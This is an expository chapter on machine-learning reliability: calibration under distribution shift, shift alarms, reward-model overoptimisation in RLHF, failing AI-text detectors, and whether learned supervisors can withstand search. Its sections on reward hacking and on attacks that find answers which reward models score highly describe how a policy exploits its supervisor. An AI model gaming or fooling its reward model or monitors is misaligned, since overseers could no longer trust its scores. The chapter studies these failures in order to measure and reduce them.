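Calibrating a network on familiar data does not ensure that its confidence will fall when its accuracy does, so confidence may not be a useful warning on unfamiliar data. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80 percent of the inputs to which it assigns 80 percent confidence. Developers can often achieve this on familiar data by temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one constant $T$ before the softmax. If two classes have scores 4 apart, the softmax gives the higher one 98 percent. With $T = 2$, the gap halves and the confidence drops to 88 percent. But developers choose $T$ on familiar examples, so if a shift in the data lowers accuracy to 60 percent, the method does not lower the confidence to match.

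*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even a moderate shift. Lehmann's group found the same problem in newer models. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders to label satellite and aerial pictures, then added artificial cloud, motion blur or sensor noise to the pictures at five levels of severity.

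Average accuracy was 84 percent on clean pictures, 34 percent at the middle level of cloud and 15 percent at the highest. Confidence fell much less, so almost every model became overconfident. For encoders trained on satellite or aerial pictures, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at the middle level of cloud was 40 percentage points, and temperature scaling left it unchanged. Averaging several classifiers helped somewhat. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that tends to become less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean pictures. The encoders stayed fixed, so a network trained end to end might behave differently.

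Abstention means declining to answer when confidence is low, usually so that a person can decide. It works only if the network is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which was mostly true on clean pictures. As the corruption grew worse, the accuracy gained by dropping the least confident tenth of the answers shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident encoders, dropping them lowered accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, nearly every picture passed a confidence threshold. Adversarial images are even harder to catch this way, since Hein's group found that a network could be almost 100 percent confident in them.

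Instead of relying on confidence, a developer can try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly, for example by comparing them with the training data. Such a detector can react to changes that do no harm, and Lohn points out that it reveals little about how the network will perform on what it flags. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed an alarm that responds to harmful shifts in particular. It works with models that make predictions from tables of data, such as health records, and it does not need correct labels for the new cases:

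1. Set aside some familiar cases with known labels as anchors.
2. Briefly retrain the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying right on the anchors.
3. Record the loss on the anchors. If the new batch resembles the anchors, the two goals conflict and the loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can meet both goals and the loss falls.
4. Raise the alarm if the loss is lower than in nearly all of $K$ earlier runs on familiar batches.

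If the alarm threshold is set at the lowest 5 percent of 99 earlier runs, the probability of a false alarm on a familiar batch is at most 5 percent plus 1/100, or 6 percent. The alarm has no matching guarantee of catching harmful shifts, because the proof of detection covers only very severe shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where the researchers checked it. In practice, the alarm did at least as well as 15 other methods on harmful shifts. Because it tests a whole batch at once, it cannot identify which predictions are wrong.

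After an alarm, something else has to take over from the network. In a driver-assistance system this can be the driver, so the system can be safe even if the network often fails. Lohn notes that relying on the driver becomes less useful as automation increases, because nobody may be ready to take control. A car can also rely more on radar when its camera is unreliable, but it then depends on fewer sensors.

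### Optimising against a reward model

Developers often check a network with a learned supervisor, which is a trained network that scores, filters or monitors another system's output. For language models, they commonly use a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The developers then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

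A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, and training rewards an increase in either one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on answers where its error is large and positive. The ostrich attack searched for a classifier's errors in much the same way. Nobody sets out to fool the reward model in RLHF, but the policy can move much further from its starting point than the attack could move a photograph while keeping the change invisible.

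Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

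They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original policy, which is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's answers. Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the new and original policies give to an answer. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

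$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score changes as follows.

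| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy score keeps rising, so someone watching only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and checked that it predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL divergence during training stopped the policy earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

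Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. An answer whose proxy score is 2 points above average then has a gold score 1 point above average, on average. The gold gain is only half the proxy gain, but more optimisation never makes it negative. Gao's group therefore attributes the decline mainly to distribution shift. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a proxy may score length highly, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the training data.

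The experiment leaves out part of the problem, because the gold model is itself a network and people's labels may not match what they want. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao's group warns that the curves might not hold for stronger policies.

### Later measurements and remedies

Similar declines appear in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained using a network that judges images, reports that the evaluation of one such network hid failures in exactly the cases that optimisation amplifies.

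Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a newer kind of supervisor, a language model that marks each answer against a written list of criteria. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, with rewards from an inexpensive judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one from another company marked the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias could not have made its score fall while the other rose.

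The researchers then removed a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always earn a reward. On the science questions the final score was about 53 percent instead of 46. The peak was only about two points higher and the later decline was still 16 to 18 points, so the method slows over-optimisation but does not prevent it.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score, so going from three rounds to nine would add only as much as going from one to three. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated the procedure and found that over-optimisation diminished with each round, but the improvement began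 to level off after three.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. This attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading reward models, which gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers then added such answers to the training data as bad examples. With reward models trained on this data, RLHF could run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit errors. After two rounds of adversarial training the attack stopped working, but as with the Go defences, a different attack might still work.

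More comparisons help more slowly than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the true gain $\Delta$ from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in the quality of answers, and $p$ is the share of them that are relevant to a given question. The data cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. The best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve is typically no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above average, so the gain grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of $N$. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38 percent. A developer who raises $K$ much beyond the logarithm of $M$ gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

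The proof assumes that nothing can be learned about one answer's quality from another's, but real reward models generalise between similar answers. Aouad's group therefore also ran an experiment like Gao's, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the predicted curve accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but curves proportional to $M$ or its square root fitted far worse.

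### A monitor on unfamiliar text

A monitor can fail even when nothing has been optimised to fool it. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish human from machine writing. Their data covered ten domains, including news, reviews and stories. They held out each domain in turn, training on the other nine and testing on the one held out.

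The detector was at least 95 percent confident in 99.4 percent of its answers, but only 69 percent of these confident answers were right. It labeled 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4 percent) as machine-written with near certainty. A teacher or editor who relied on it for a new kind of writing would accuse most of the honest authors of using a machine.

This is hard to see in the average AUC, a common summary score also used for the pneumonia classifier. It was 0.934, because the detector still usually ranked machine texts above human ones. But a working detector needs a threshold. When the threshold was adjusted to each new domain so that only 1 percent of human texts triggered it, the detector caught 59 percent of machine texts, compared with 80 percent on familiar domains. Choosing that threshold requires labelled examples from the new domain, which a user may not have. Detection fell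 further on an entirely different collection. A detector trained on student theses and paper abstracts caught 92 percent of the machine texts in its own collection, but only 3.5 percent in the ten-domain one.

Combining data from several collections did not close the gap. Shen's group did better by adapting the detector with ten labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, then mixing the adapted version's answers with the original's. This raised the score from 59 percent to 69 percent. This fix helps only after someone has noticed the shift and labelled some of the new texts.

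### Would enough capacity remove the errors?

In 2018 the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether errors of this kind are permanent. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack Davis, quotes both. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learns, meaning inputs that look typical of the training distribution but get the wrong answer. He thought that a powerful intelligence would be able to find them, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them all.

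Christiano's best guess was that classifying every small variation of an image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly. He expected adversarial training to produce a robust network if the network was large enough and had enough data.

The disagreement is more about learned supervisors than about photographs. Suppose a network rates whether an action would be good, and its ratings are right in almost every natural case. If another system searches a vast number of possible actions for the one the network scores highest, it may find one of the rare cases where the network is wrong. Christiano thinks developers could eventually train a network that withstands such a search, while Yudkowsky thinks the search would keep finding errors.

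Davis leaned cautiously towards Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers adversarially, then searched for image changes with an L2 norm of up to 30 that fooled them. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes that fooled the networks also altered the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The robust networks apparently relied on much the same features as people do. Davis took this as a clue that better and perhaps more expensive methods could remove the squiggles, though he said he was not an expert.

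One commenter replied that adversarial training only treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on particular features. Adversarial training also requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and the right answer for each altered input. With photographs, developers can assume that a tiny change doesn't alter the label. They can't rely on a similar rule for a network that judges actions, because a powerful search may propose anything. Asking people for the right answers would be slow, and people may have adversarial examples too, as Gaziv's experiment suggests.

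Later results support part of each view. Christiano was right that more data and larger networks help, since both have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But for the networks that Bartoldson's group studied, matching human performance would take an impractical amount of computation, even on tiny pictures with a strict limit on the changes. Nine rounds of adversarial training did not protect KataGo from a newly trained opponent, even though the rules of Go define exactly what an attacker may do and who has won. A network that judges open-ended actions is harder to make robust than an image classifier or KataGo. Christiano's prediction depends on having "enough" capacity and data, so these failures cannot refute it, but they give developers no reason to assume that their present supervisors can withstand a determined search for inputs that fool them.

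### Which attacks are realistic?

Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker whose changes must be too small to see. Justin Gilmer, who led the sphere experiment, and other colleagues questioned this assumption in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply.

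Few attacks require an invisible change to the input. A spammer can write any message that still sells the product. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. An invisible change is worth the effort only when a person also looks at the input, would object to a visible change, and still leaves the decision to the network.

An attack on a physical object also has to work through a camera, which adds blur and changes the light. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes how researchers printed adversarial pictures on ordinary paper and photographed them with a smartphone. The photographs still fooled a classifier, which labelled a washer as a safe. This fits Tabacof and Valle's finding that adversarial images can withstand noise larger than the change that created them. OpenAI also suggested that stickers or paint could make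 a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a different sign. The printed pictures make this plausible, but a classifier's mistake on one photograph is weak evidence that a car would make the same mistake, because a car's camera captures a sign many times from different distances and the car may have other sensors or a map.

The rule about small changes remains convenient for research because the correct label stays the same, so nobody has to check thousands of altered pictures. But it is a poor guide to the risk for a reward model, because training a policy against one routinely involves searching for high-scoring answers, and these need not resemble any that people have compared. A developer who wants to know how much optimisation a reward model can withstand learns more from the kind of test Bukharin's group ran, in which they trained a policy solely to find bad answers with high scores.
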